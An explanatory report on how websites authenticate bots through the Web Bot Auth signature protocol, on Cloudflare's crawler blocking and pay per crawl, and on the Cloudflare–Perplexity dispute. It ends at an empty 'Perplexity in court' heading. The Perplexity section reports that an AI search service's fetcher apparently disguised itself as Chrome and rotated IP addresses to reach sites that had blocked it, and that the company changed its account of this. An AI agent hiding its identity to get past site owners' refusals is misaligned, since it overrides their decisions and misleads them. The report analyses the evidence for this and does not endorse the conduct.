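# Cloudflare, web publishers and the authentication of AI agents and crawlers

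## How can a website tell which bot is visiting, and what does Web Bot Auth add?

Much of the traffic that reaches a website comes from software rather than a person using a browser. In September 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, by the trade journalist Rijo (2026), put the machine share of requests at 57.4%. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages in bulk for the company or person that runs it. Search engines use crawlers to build their indexes, and AI companies use them to collect text for training models. An AI agent is software that visits and acts on websites to carry out a user's task, such as finding a flight or ordering groceries. The word "bot" covers both. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that many agents, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, run on a cloud computer far from the user, so the site's owner sees the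 agent and not the person behind it.

A site owner may welcome some bots and not others. A newspaper, for example, might allow search crawlers but refuse training crawlers. Sites traditionally state which bots may fetch which pages in a file called robots.txt. Nothing enforces this file, and CrowdSec (2026), a security company, compares it to a sign that says "please don't". It also depends on bots giving their true names, because its rules refer to crawlers by name.

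Enforcement, where it exists, often happens at a content delivery network, a company whose servers sit between visitors and a site to speed up delivery and filter traffic. Cloudflare runs such a network for a large share of the web, so its decision about one bot can affect many sites at once. It keeps a list of verified bots, which it has checked and found to be well behaved and honest about their identity. Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025) gives search indexing and scanning for security flaws as typical work for these bots. Verified bots skip the tests that Cloudflare uses to catch automated visitors, and site owners can write rules for whole categories of them. A rule for academic research, for instance, lets in the Bibliothèque nationale de France and the Library of Congress. In August 2025, Cloudflare's *The age of agents* added a separate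 category, signed agents, for software that end users direct. This system depends on Cloudflare knowing that a visitor is the bot it claims to be.

### Why names and addresses fail

A bot identifies itself in its user agent string, a line of text that anyone can copy. Honest operators also have a reason to leave their own name out of it. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an operator whose agent drives a Chromium browser may want it to identify itself as Chromium so that pages render properly. Cloudflare's own URL Scanner does this, using the user agent string of Chrome 119 on Windows in a sample request that Cloudflare published.

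Sites have therefore relied on the IP address a request comes from. The operator publishes the address ranges its bot uses, and the site checks each visitor against the list. This works less well when the bot runs on rented cloud servers. The cloud provider owns the address, and both the provider and the bot's operator publish it, but little evidence links it to the business renting it. Tenants share addresses and providers reassign them. An operator can buy a dedicated block, but Meunier and Major describe that as expensive, slow and a job for specialists, and the block may have a bad reputation from earlier use. Until 2025 Cloudflare asked operators who wanted their bots verified to supply address ranges or reverse DNS names (the domain names registered for an address), and checking these took manual work.

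An operator could also share a secret password with every site it visits. This can work with a few partners, but it is impractical for a crawler with many sites to visit, because any of them could leak the password, and changing it means telling them all.

### A signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth is a protocol by which a bot signs its web requests so that a site can check which published key signed them. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing web requests that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open standards body, published in February 2024 as RFC 9421. The draft of 1 September 2026, by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google, mainly aims to let a site tell that it is dealing with the same party as last time, without any prior arrangement between them.

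The operator generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key and publishes the public key. Software that holds the private key can sign a piece of text, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The scheme's security depends on nobody being able to forge a signature from the public key alone.

The operator then publishes the public key in a key directory, a file at a fixed path on its own domain (`/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`). The draft also lets the operator point to a key file at another address, or to a type of metadata document borrowed from the login standard OAuth.

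From then on the bot adds three headers, or lines of metadata, to each request. Signature-Agent gives the address where the keys are. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, along with four required parameters: the time of signing (`created`), the time the signature expires (`expires`), a fingerprint of the key (`keyid`) and a fixed label (`tag`) showing that the signature is meant for this protocol. Signature holds the signature itself, which must cover at least the Signature-Agent entry and either the domain the bot is visiting or the full address of the page.

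Take an invented crawler, ExampleBot, whose operator owns crawler.example and which wants a page from news.example at noon UTC on 1 December 2026. With the long values cut short, its request looks like this:

```
GET /politics/story-41 HTTP/1.1
Host: news.example
User-Agent: ExampleBot/2.0
Signature-Agent: sig="https://crawler.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
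    created=1796126400;expires=1796126460;
    keyid="kX3v...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:mZ81...:
```

The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970 and are sixty seconds apart. `@authority` stands for the domain in the Host line. Before sending the request, the bot's software listed the covered items in a short text (the domain news.example, the address of the key directory, the parameters) and signed that text with the private key.

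On the other side, the server for news.example, or the content delivery network in front of it, does the following:

1. It reads the three headers and confirms that the tag is `web-bot-auth`.
2. It looks in its store for the key that crawler.example publishes under that fingerprint. If it has none, it fetches the directory and keeps a copy for later requests.
3. It writes out the covered items again from the request as it arrived, and checks the signature against that text with the public key. A changed domain or a changed expiry time gives a different text, and the check fails.
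4. It compares the expiry time with its own clock.

If everything matches, the server can log the request under the address of the directory it fetched, and the site owner can admit, slow down or block that address, as with IP addresses today. Meunier and Major say the server must look up the address and the key as a pair. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key in their own directory, let the server fetch and store it, and then sign a request that names crawler.example. A server that searched by fingerprint alone would find the attacker's key, accept the signature and attribute the request to ExampleBot. ExampleBot's real operator could neither notice nor stop this, because nobody would have fetched its directory.

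Sites identify a bot by its directory's address rather than its key, so they still recognise it after the operator replaces the key. To do this, the operator publishes the new key beside the old one, switches its bots to the new key, and then deletes the old one.

Cloudflare is the protocol's largest promoter, but its implementation departs from this in two ways. First, according to Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation as of 29 June 2026, the operator registers by submitting its key directory through a form in a Cloudflare account, and Cloudflare's servers then check signatures against keys they already hold. The draft is meant to work without any prior relationship. Second, the September draft requires the labelled form of Signature-Agent that ExampleBot uses above (`sig="https://..."`), while Cloudflare accepts only the older form, a bare address in quotation marks, and its documentation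 lists the labelled form among the reasons for a failed check. Under those rules, a bot that followed the September draft exactly would have failed Cloudflare's verification.

### Impostors and replays

Suppose a scraper copies only ExampleBot's user agent string and sends no signature. The site then has only that string to identify the scraper, and anyone can fake it. The missing signature shows that the scraper isn't ExampleBot only if the site's owner knows that the real ExampleBot signs every request.

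Suppose the scraper also adds the three headers. It can name crawler.example as its directory, but it doesn't have ExampleBot's private key. If it signs with its own key and gives that key's fingerprint, the server won't find the key in the directory and must not attribute the request to crawler.example. If it gives ExampleBot's fingerprint instead, the server will find ExampleBot's public key, but the signature will fail verification. The scraper's remaining option is to publish its own directory on a domain it controls, perhaps one with a similar name. The signature would then be valid, but it would link the request to that domain, not to crawler.example.

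When a request fails any step of the check, Cloudflare falls back to older methods of identifying bots rather than automatically rejecting it, though the company said in July 2025 that it would limit such fallbacks as the system matured. Meunier and Major advise site operators to distinguish "invalid" requests from "unverified" ones. A request may be unverified because the directory at crawler.example is offline, for example, which is not evidence about who sent it.

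The harder problem is replay, in which an attacker without the key copies the headers from one of ExampleBot's genuine requests and sends them again. HTTPS encrypts requests in transit, so the attacker would most likely get them from somewhere that handles them unencrypted, such as a proxy or a server's logs. The signature in the example covers the domain but not the page, so until it expires it will verify for any page on news.example and any type of request, including one that submits data. It won't verify on other sites, because their domains don't match. An attacker who captures it ten seconds after noon therefore has fifty seconds to pass as ExampleBot on news.example.

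A longer expiry time gives an attacker more time to reuse a captured request. The draft recommends a maximum of 24 hours, which still gives an attacker a long time. Cloudflare recommends short intervals and notes that "A minute is often sufficient" for a request to arrive before it expires. However, its own sample request is valid for an hour, and the one it published for URL Scanner is valid for just over three hours. Operators who copy these samples will use much longer expiry times than Cloudflare recommends.

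An operator can limit replays by having the signature cover more of the request. Covering the path confines a replay to one page, and covering the method stops an attacker from turning a read request into a write request. Covering the body requires an additional header, which the draft leaves optional because most bots only read. A nonce, or one-time value, lets a server reject any signature it has already seen. The draft lets each site set its own policy on nonces, and a large network would have to share a record of them across all its servers to catch a repeat. According to Rijo, Cloudflare does not check nonces, so its main protection against exact copies is the expiry time.

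A stolen private key does more damage than a stolen signature, and the draft has no way to revoke a key. The operator can only delete the key from its directory and wait for each site to refresh its stored copy. The draft's sample directory allows sites to keep that copy for up to a day. Meunier and Major call short signature lifetimes the only faster remedy, but these help mainly against captured signatures. A thief with the key can keep signing new requests, which each site will accept until it refreshes its copy.

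### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a given address signed the covered parts of the message. Meunier and Major write that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone has authorised the request. A spammer can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. If site owners block the domain, the spammer can register another. The protocol is not designed to prevent this, since it is meant for honest operators who want to be recognised.

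The site owner still has to decide whom to let in. The identity specialist Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software sent a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it. Cloudflare has argued much the same, writing that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans."

The gap is wider for agents than for crawlers. A crawler acts for its operator, so the operator's reputation is a fair guide to its conduct, but an agent acts for whichever user is instructing it. Web Bot Auth does not authenticate that user or record who delegated what to whom. In one example from the draft, a woman's agent uses a remote browser service to fetch a page, and both sign the request. The signatures show that the service forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent had authorised the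 service to act for it. There are good reasons for leaving the user out. Flanagan worries that information exchanged to build trust in an agent could let different services link one person's activities, such as searching for a new job or managing an illness, and the draft warns against tying keys to individual people.

Most requests carry no signature, and under the draft a site can't infer anything about the sender from that. The sender may be a person or a bot, so the protocol is not a test for telling humans from machines. Nor is a bot evading anything merely because it doesn't sign its requests. Site owners can still treat unsigned visitors as they like, but the draft gives them no grounds for treating those visitors worse.

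### From proposal to draft standard

Meunier (2025) presented the first two drafts to the IETF's HTTP group on 14 May 2025, and Cloudflare published its proposal the next day. On 1 July, Cloudflare built the signatures into its verified bots program and opened a private trial of pay per crawl, which lets a site charge a crawler for each page request and therefore requires knowing which crawler is visiting. The agenda for an initial IETF meeting on 21 July listed speaking slots for Cloudflare, the BBC, Vercel, Google and OpenAI, among others (IETF, 2025).

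The IETF chartered a working group on bot authentication on 23 October 2025. *WG Action* (2025), the announcement from the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), covers crawlers for search and AI training, web archivers, link checkers and agents that act for end users. It excludes authenticating the users themselves, rating bots' reputations, and telling unsigned bots from people. It also set deadlines for sending documents to the IESG, which approves standards: April 2026 for the authentication method and for a way to convey further information about a bot, and August 2026 for operational guidance.

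The working group missed all three deadlines. It adopted its first document, the draft by Meunier and Major, on 1 September 2026, the day after the last deadline. On 2 September, the draft's IETF status page listed it as a working group document that had not gone to the steering group. In July, the group's agenda still gave equal time to a rival proposal for anonymous bot authentication (IETF, 2026). The September draft lapses on 5 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it. Until the steering group approves a text, details such as the form of Signature-Agent can change again, and companies that have already deployed the protocol would then have to adopt the changes or diverge from the draft.

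### Who signs and who checks

Companies deployed Web Bot Auth well ahead of the standard. Rijo reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was signing its requests, and Vercel, Shopify and the login company Stytch had shipped support for the protocol. Visa and Mastercard had built schemes for purchases by agents on the same foundation. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service where other companies run agents, signs browser traffic with the service's own key, and Amazon plans separate keys for each customer. Until those arrive, the signature lets a site recognise the service but not tell one customer's agent from another's.

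Google added Google-Agent to its crawler documentation in March 2026 and published guidance on checking the agent's signatures in May, but it calls the implementation experimental and signs only some requests. It advises sites to keep IP address and reverse DNS checks as the default and to use signatures as a supplement.

Jérôme Segura, head of threat research at the bot-detection company DataDome, noticed signed requests from Meta's Muse agent and the crawler Meta-WebIndexer beginning around 12 October 2026. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reported the finding at the end of that month. Segura said the number of signed requests was rising but still small, and gave no count. Meta has not announced the signing, and Segura inferred from the traffic that the company is testing it. Meta's public crawler documentation at the time described only address-based verification.

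Cloudflare validates signatures across its network, and DataDome validates those on Meta's requests. A site can also check signatures itself, since the keys are public.

Google and Meta sign only part of their traffic, so a site owner cannot safely reject an unsigned request that claims to come from either company, because it may well be genuine. Signatures are already useful for admitting known bots, but much less useful for blocking false ones. Segura advises sites dealing with Meta's agents to keep fingerprinting the visitor's browser as well.

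## What do publishers want, and do Cloudflare's controls and charges provide it?

For decades publishers let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent them readers, who saw ads or bought subscriptions. Publishers now complain that AI companies copy the pages but send very few readers, because a chatbot or an AI summary answers people's questions without their having to visit the site.

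Cloudflare measures this imbalance as a crawl-to-referral ratio, the number of pages a company's bots fetch for each visitor its services send to a site. The trade publication PPC Land reported ratios of 38,000 for Anthropic and 1,091 for OpenAI in July 2025. For the first quarter of 2026, inblog's *Pay Per Crawl* gives roughly 24,000 for Anthropic, 1,300 for OpenAI and 5 for Googlebot, Google's main crawler, citing an analysis of Cloudflare's public traffic data.

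Cloudflare takes these measurements on its own network and sells tools for blocking crawlers, so it has an interest in the result. The ratio also combines different kinds of crawling. Training crawlers don't send readers to publishers, so a company that trains heavily will score badly however many visitors its search product refers. Training made up 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Cloudflare's review of the first year of its campaign for publishers.

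There is evidence from elsewhere, though, about Google, the company with the best ratio. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result 8% of the time when Google showed an AI summary and 15% when it didn't. They clicked a link inside the summary 1% of the time. Google called the method "flawed". PPC Land also cites Ahrefs, a search marketing firm, which linked AI summaries to a 34.5% drop in clicks on the top result in April 2025 and a 58% drop in February 2026.

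### Payment, control or traffic

Cloudflare's July 2025 press release announcing default blocking included statements from several dozen supporters (Cloudflare, 2025). The statements show that these supporters want different things, but they aren't a survey of the industry, because Cloudflare chose whom to quote.

The large publishers mostly want payment. Roger Lynch of Condé Nast called the move a step toward "a fair value exchange". Neil Vogel of Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.) said the company could now give access only to AI partners willing to make fair arrangements. The Associated Press and the News/Media Alliance, a trade group, also spoke of fair compensation or a more equitable exchange. These publishers use blocking mainly as a bargaining tool and would lift a block for an AI company that paid them.

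Others put permission first. Jason Kint of Digital Content Next, another trade group, said "Permission is the law when it comes to copyrighted content". Darragh Lucey, who runs the small Half Baked Newsletter, wanted control over its content and didn't mention money. Kint's legal claim is disputed. The journalist Mathew Ingram argues that indexing pages to train a model should count as fair use under US copyright law, and notes that a couple of court decisions support this view, with restrictions.

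A third concern is losing readers. Chris Richmond of the fact-checking site Snopes worried that falling traffic would push most premium publishers behind paywalls. Sanjana Hattotuwa of Groundviews, a civic journalism site, said that small outlets rely on traffic to survive, and that international visibility is often their only protection against censorship. Such an outlet can't simply block every bot, and it can't easily negotiate either. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the publishing software Drupal, pointed out that large sites can afford to detect crawlers and some can strike licensing deals, while most creators can do neither. He backed Cloudflare's plan but said it "isn't complete".

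About 17% of sites on Cloudflare block AI training and under 1% refuse search, according to *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026). These figures give only a rough idea of how common these wishes are among publishers, because they cover all kinds of sites and some owners may have kept a default setting. Many businesses want the opposite of what publishers want. *Say it once* (Lee, August 2026), a Cloudflare post, gives the example of a shop that would be glad for AI companies to crawl and train on its whole catalogue, so that chatbots recommend its sofas.

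### How pay per crawl works

Cloudflare offered pay per crawl as an alternative to giving pages away or blocking crawlers altogether. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes a private trial in which the site owner sets one price per request for the whole domain, and then chooses for each crawler whether to allow it free, charge it or block it. Suppose the owner of news.example charges ExampleBot one cent:

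1. ExampleBot's operator registers its key directory with Cloudflare. Both the operator and the site owner enter payment details in their Cloudflare accounts.
2. ExampleBot sends a signed request for a page. Cloudflare first applies the site's existing firewall and bot rules, so a crawler that those rules block never sees a price.
3. Cloudflare's server replies with HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", and the header `crawler-price: USD 0.01`. The web's designers reserved this code for payments long ago, but hardly anyone used it.
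4. ExampleBot's software decides whether the page is worth a cent. If so, it repeats the request with the header `crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01`, which counts as agreement to pay.
5. The server sends the page, along with `crawler-charged: USD 0.01`, and Cloudflare records the sale.
6. Cloudflare adds up the sales, charges the operator and pays the publisher. It acts as merchant of record, meaning the party that formally handles the transaction.

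A crawler can avoid the first refusal by including its maximum price in the initial request. If ExampleBot's first request includes `crawler-max-price: USD 0.02`, it gets the page immediately and pays the site's price of one cent. If the site charged three cents, ExampleBot would get the 402 reply instead.

The site owner can also set "charge" for a crawler whose operator has no account. This works as a block, except that the operator learns from the reply that access is for sale.

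Billing of this kind depends on knowing who sent each request. If crawlers were identified only by name, any scraper could call itself ExampleBot and leave ExampleBot's operator with the bill, and the operator could dispute every charge by saying someone else had incurred it. Cloudflare therefore requires Web Bot Auth signatures, but its sample signature doesn't cover the price header. If operators sign paid requests the same way, an attacker could replay one with a price attached, at the operator's expense.

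Signatures also don't make anyone pay. Crawler operators have a reason to sign and pay only if the site can block crawlers that do neither, including those that pose as human visitors.

### What a site might earn

In an example with invented numbers, AI crawlers request 500,000 pages a month from a news site that charges one cent per request. If every crawler paid, the site would earn 6,000,000 × $0.01 = $60,000 a year. If only a tenth of the requests came from crawlers that agreed to pay, it would earn $6,000. Those crawlers would have a reason to stop fetching pages that hadn't changed. Cloudflare says such repeat visits make up more than half of the crawling by bots it considers legitimate. At that rate, the site's income would fall below $3,000 without them.

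Figures on pay per crawl are scarce. Weiss and colleagues don't give its total revenue, a typical price or the number of paying crawlers. They count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but that count starts two years before pay per crawl did, and they describe licensing as still largely bespoke. Godberry Studios (2026) named the programming site Stack Overflow as the most-cited public adopter of pay per crawl in April 2026.

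Far more publishers have come forward to sell access to their content than AI companies have to buy it. Cloudflare's 2025 list of supporters included two small AI companies, ProRata AI and Linkup, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Ingram doubted from the start that the plan would work, predicting in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* that publishers would not cooperate, that AI companies would not adopt the payments in large numbers, and that even if they did, the sums would be too small to change most publishers' business. Cloudflare's founders were more hopeful in their annual letter, which said that a market was emerging and that publishers were striking better deals (Cloudflare, 2025). But Weiss and colleagues, also at Cloudflare, later came close to agreeing with Ingram about the size of the payments. They write that licensing is "unlikely to fully replace lost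 referral, advertising, and affiliate revenue".

In July 2026, Cloudflare began moving from charging per crawl to what it calls pay per use. It reasoned that an AI service may crawl a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or crawl it repeatedly and never cite it. PPC Land describes two trials. The search company Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its results, and You.com lets agents buy individual pieces of premium content when they need them. Neither trial came with published prices. Paying for use follows value more closely, but it is harder to check, because Cloudflare can count crawls on its own servers but only the search company can see what appears in its results.

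Daily agent requests on Cloudflare's network rose by more than 1,700% in a year, Search Engine Journal reported. On 4 August 2026, Cloudflare announced wallets for agents. Manic (2026) says in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* that these extend paid access beyond crawlers to any caller and any resource, and make identity optional. Pay per crawl, by contrast, bills an account afterwards, so it requires knowing whose account it is. A site that receives payment with the request has less need to know who sent it.

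### From one switch to three

Publishers who mainly want to block crawlers have fared better than those who want payment. Cloudflare introduced a one-click block on AI crawlers in September 2024, and more than a million customers had used it by July 2025. Few sites had used robots.txt to keep AI crawlers out. Cloudflare found that only 37% of the 10,000 most popular domains on its network had the file, and just 7.8% of those files disallowed OpenAI's GPTBot.

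With so few owners acting on their own, the default setting matters a great deal, and Cloudflare has changed it repeatedly:

| Announced | Default for a new site |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Cloudflare asks the owner at sign-up, and blocks AI training crawlers unless the owner allows them |
| July 2026, to start on 15 September | Cloudflare blocks training bots and agents on pages with ads, and allows search bots |
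| August 2026, replacing the July plan | Cloudflare blocks nothing, but if the owner reports earning money from ads, it disallows training |

The July 2026 change also split the single switch into three. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) defines search bots as indexing pages to answer questions later, agents as acting for a person (usually in real time), and training bots as collecting text to build models. Owners on every plan, including the free one, can allow each group, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with ads. Cloudflare treats an ad as a sign that the owner wants a human to see the page.

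Verified status lost some of its value at the same time. Cloudflare used to admit verified bots by default, but it now admits them only if the site allows their category. It also began testing a robots.txt signal that sites can use to state how much of their content a bot may reuse, from none to full reproduction. Cloudflare says a bot that abuses the signal will lose its verified status.

These controls work well for a publisher who wants to appear in OpenAI's search results but not in its training data, because OpenAI uses separate crawlers for the two. They were much less useful against a company that used one crawler for both.

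### Why Google was the hardest case

Google uses the pages Googlebot collects for both its search index and AI. Weiss and colleagues estimate that Google accounts for about 88% of referral traffic, and that its combined crawler gives it access to about twice as much information as leading AI companies get. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* reports that some publishers have left Google Search altogether, but few can afford to. Better authentication doesn't help, because publishers want to know how Google will use a page, and a signature can only prove that the request came from Googlebot.

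In July 2026 Cloudflare tried to push Google, Apple and Microsoft to split their mixed crawlers. It said that from 15 September it would judge a mixed crawler by all of its purposes, so any site that blocked training would also block Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot. Those sites would have lost search traffic. At least one owner had this problem before that date. Ipregistry's *Cloudflare's AI Blocks Are Breaking Googlebot* recounts a forum thread, reported on 4 August, by someone who had set AI training to "block" and found Cloudflare refusing Googlebot and Bingbot. Access returned as soon as the owner switched the setting off.

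Cloudflare changed course on 21 August. It added a "disallow" setting that writes a no-training rule into robots.txt and still lets a mixed crawler in for search, provided that its operator meets four conditions. As Lee sets them out, the operator must:

- respect a no-training preference in robots.txt;
- give site owners a way to opt out of AI summaries;
- show owners which of their pages were available for training, along with figures on search results;
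- show publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's ordinary search results.

Cloudflare still blocks mixed crawlers that don't meet its requirements. Rijo (2026) observes in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* that disclosure has become a condition of access.

On 15 September, the day the block on Googlebot was due to begin, Cloudflare instead introduced an "Accountable" designation, part of a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft (*Have it both ways*, 2026). According to Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026), Google and Apple honour training opt-outs, while Bing's support for the robots.txt rule was still pending. Rijo reports that Bing plans to honour it from early 2027.

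This suits publishers better than the July plan, since they can refuse training and stay in search. But it relies on a promise instead of a block, so once Googlebot has the page, the publisher depends on Google to follow the rule and on Google's own reporting to show that it did. The conditions also protect publishers less well against AI summaries, which are what reduce their clicks. An operator has to let publishers opt out of summaries, but it doesn't have to show that opting out leaves their search results unharmed, as it does for refusing training.

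More promises of this kind are coming. At the end of October, Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google, Anthropic and others to support new AI crawling opt-out standard* that the companies would back a new way for sites to refuse AI crawling.

A regulator could go further than Cloudflare. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has designated Google, which has about 90% of the country's search market, for special oversight. According to Cloudflare, the designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode and lets the authority impose legally enforceable rules on Google's conduct. Those rules were still proposals in early 2026. Cloudflare responded that publishers can't realistically block Googlebot, so they have to accept the use of their work in AI answers that send back little or no traffic. If the authority makes its rules final, Google could face significant sanctions for breaking them. Cloudflare's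 main sanction is to block Googlebot, which would cut its customers off from their largest source of readers.

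## What happened between Cloudflare and Perplexity?

Blocking a bot works only if the bot stays away or the site can recognise it when it returns. Perplexity runs an AI search service that answers questions by reading and summarising web pages. On 4 August 2025, Cloudflare accused it of disguising its bots to return to sites that had blocked them. Perplexity had two declared bots at the time, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User.

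### Cloudflare's test

Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Cloudflare's account of the test, say that it began with customer complaints. These customers had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and set firewall rules against both of its bots, but Perplexity could still get their content. Cloudflare confirmed that the rules were stopping the two declared bots, and then ran an experiment:

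1. It bought several new domains, which no search engine had indexed and which nobody could have discovered from public sources.
2. It gave each site a robots.txt file that disallowed all bots, and firewall rules that blocked Perplexity's declared ones.
3. It asked Perplexity questions about the domains and watched which visitors arrived.

Perplexity answered with details of the pages' contents. According to Cloudflare, Perplexity's declared bot visited first. After Cloudflare blocked it, a visitor arrived with the user agent string of Chrome 124 on a Mac. This visitor used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges and switched addresses and networks when blocked. When Cloudflare stopped that visitor too, Perplexity drew on other websites and its answers became vaguer, which suggests that the disguised visits had supplied the details.

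Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. OpenAI's bot ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt, found that the site disallowed it, and stopped. Cloudflare then removed that rule and showed the bot a block page, and it stopped again. No other visitor came to the site after the bot stopped in either case. Corral and colleagues don't say how many domains or questions they used for either service, and they didn't publish their logs.

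Cloudflare also estimated that, across its whole network, Perplexity's declared bot made 20 to 25 million requests a day and the undeclared one made 3 to 6 million. The undeclared bot visited tens of thousands of domains. The Chrome string alone couldn't identify its traffic, because real Chrome users send the same string. Cloudflare says it recognised the bot by a fingerprint built from machine learning and network signals, but doesn't list the signals.

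Visits to a test site are fairly easy to attribute. Nobody else knew the address, so any visitor that arrived after the question was almost certainly acting for Perplexity. The network-wide estimate is less certain because it assumes that visitors with the same fingerprint on other sites were also acting for Perplexity. If the fingerprint was too broad, the estimate includes other companies' traffic.

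Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its verified bots list and added the disguised crawler's fingerprint to its rule that blocks AI crawlers, a rule free customers can also use. It said customers who already blocked bots in general had been protected, because its systems had scored the disguised crawler as a bot. The customers who complained had blocked Perplexity by name, and a bot can get around such a rule by changing its name.

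### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity responded the same day with *Agents or Bots?* (2025), which argues that fetching a page to answer a user's question isn't crawling. A crawler visits millions of pages to build a database, whether or not anyone has asked for them, while an assistant reads a page to answer a question someone has just asked, and uses it immediately. Perplexity said it neither stored these pages nor trained models on them. It pointed out that Google also lets fetches requested by a user take priority over robots.txt. It said that if Cloudflare could treat such a tool as malicious, the same reasoning would apply to email clients and web browsers, and people's access would depend on whether "infrastructure controllers" approved of their software.

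Perplexity also argued that Cloudflare had counted the wrong traffic. It attributed the 3 to 6 million requests to BrowserBase, which provides cloud-based browsers, and said it used BrowserBase only for "highly specialized tasks", with fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It added that Cloudflare's diagram of its crawling looked nothing like its real system, and that Cloudflare had hidden its methods and declined to answer questions. Perplexity concluded that Cloudflare had either wanted publicity or misread the traffic.

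### What the evidence supports

The experiment's results fit Perplexity's description of its fetches better than they fit crawling. A crawler that follows links could not have found the test domains, so Perplexity presumably visited them because Cloudflare's staff asked about them. The test therefore doesn't show that Perplexity was secretly collecting pages in bulk.

But this doesn't answer the main charge, which was evasion. The complaining customers had blocked Perplexity-User as well as PerplexityBot, so they had refused the fetches that Perplexity was defending. The comparison with Google applies to ignoring robots.txt, but not to getting past a firewall by identifying as a browser. Perplexity's statement doesn't mention the test sites or explain why a visitor identifying itself as Chrome arrived after the declared bot had failed.

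The BrowserBase explanation is more convincing about the volume of traffic. If Perplexity's figure is right, Cloudflare overestimated the undeclared traffic by a factor of at least 67 (3 million divided by 45,000). This could plausibly have happened if Perplexity read the test pages through BrowserBase and Cloudflare's fingerprint also matched the traffic of BrowserBase's other customers. Even then, Perplexity would have been responsible for the visits to the test sites, since it would have hired the browser that made them.

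Perplexity's account also changed. Harrison (2025), in *Debating The Open Internet*, notes that the company first said the bot "isn't even ours" and then acknowledged using BrowserBase. He also describes an earlier case that doesn't depend on Cloudflare's evidence. In June 2024, a site owner blocked Perplexity in robots.txt but found that it could still summarise his article. His logs showed that the visit came from an automated browser that didn't give Perplexity's name. Harrison concludes that Perplexity was doing what Cloudflare said it was. He is probably right about the disguised visits, but the evidence doesn't show how common they were.

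Outsiders can't settle the dispute because they don't have Cloudflare's records of what reached its network or Perplexity's records of what its software requested. They would need both to learn how many of the 3 to 6 million requests were Perplexity's, and whether its software used BrowserBase because a site had blocked Perplexity. Only Perplexity can show whether it discarded the pages afterwards.

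### A browser or a crawler?

People who want sites to treat an assistant like a browser argue that anyone may open a public page in Firefox, so software that opens the same page at that person's request should have the same access. Some of the users Harrison quotes also think it is fine for the assistant to identify itself as a browser.

Publishers judge these fetches by what the site gets in return. One told Harrison's readers that each fetch makes the user less likely to visit the site. Another wrote that agents "don't act as humans just because humans triggered them" and that they don't see ads or sign up for newsletters.

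The stronger argument depends on the page:

When a subscriber's assistant opens a paywalled article in the subscriber's own browser, the publisher has been paid and the comparison with a browser works well. But an assistant that gets the full text for a non-subscriber is doing something a browser wouldn't, because the non-subscriber's browser would show only the paywall. An assistant that sends the article to its operator's servers also lets the operator keep it or reuse it for other people, as a crawler's operator could, and the publisher can't see whether that happens. In a later court case about its Comet browser, Perplexity said it deletes images of users' sessions within 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*. Those copies can therefore outlast the question that prompted them.

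The publishers' argument is strongest for **a page with ads**, because the publisher earns money when a person's browser displays the ads and usually nothing when an assistant takes the text. Defenders of assistants can reply that many people use ad blockers, and nobody calls their browsers crawlers. But a site can detect an ad blocker and ask the visitor to turn it off or leave, which it can't do with an assistant that passes for an ordinary reader.

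A shop makes money from a sale whether the customer buys through an agent or a browser. This is the best case for treating the agent as the customer's browser. But the shop may also sell advertising, and it may have to deal with the customer if the agent orders the wrong thing. A small shop might welcome agents that a large one with its own shopping assistant would rather keep out.

In all three cases, the user's request is a good reason to give the assistant whatever that user could get, but a weak reason for the assistant to hide its identity after a site has refused it, because sites are allowed to turn away people too. Perplexity is right that users can lose access to a public page because of the software they chose. Cloudflare has since accepted part of Perplexity's distinction by giving agents their own setting, though site owners can still block them.

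### Would signatures have prevented the dispute?

Signatures would not have prevented the disguised visits. Site owners were already blocking Perplexity-User by the name it gave, and a signature would only have made that identification more reliable. The disputed requests used Chrome's name, so a missing signature would have revealed nothing about them. Cloudflare had to find the bot by fingerprinting, and the two companies disagree about whether Cloudflare's fingerprint was accurate.

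Corral and colleagues praised OpenAI for signing its ChatGPT agent's requests. But the bot in their comparison was ChatGPT-User, which impressed them by obeying robots.txt and accepting a block.

Signatures could have helped with the disagreement over traffic volume. If BrowserBase had signed its traffic with a separate key for each customer, Cloudflare could have counted Perplexity's share. Signatures also let a bot identify itself while using a browser's user agent, as Cloudflare's URL Scanner does.

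### Perplexity in court

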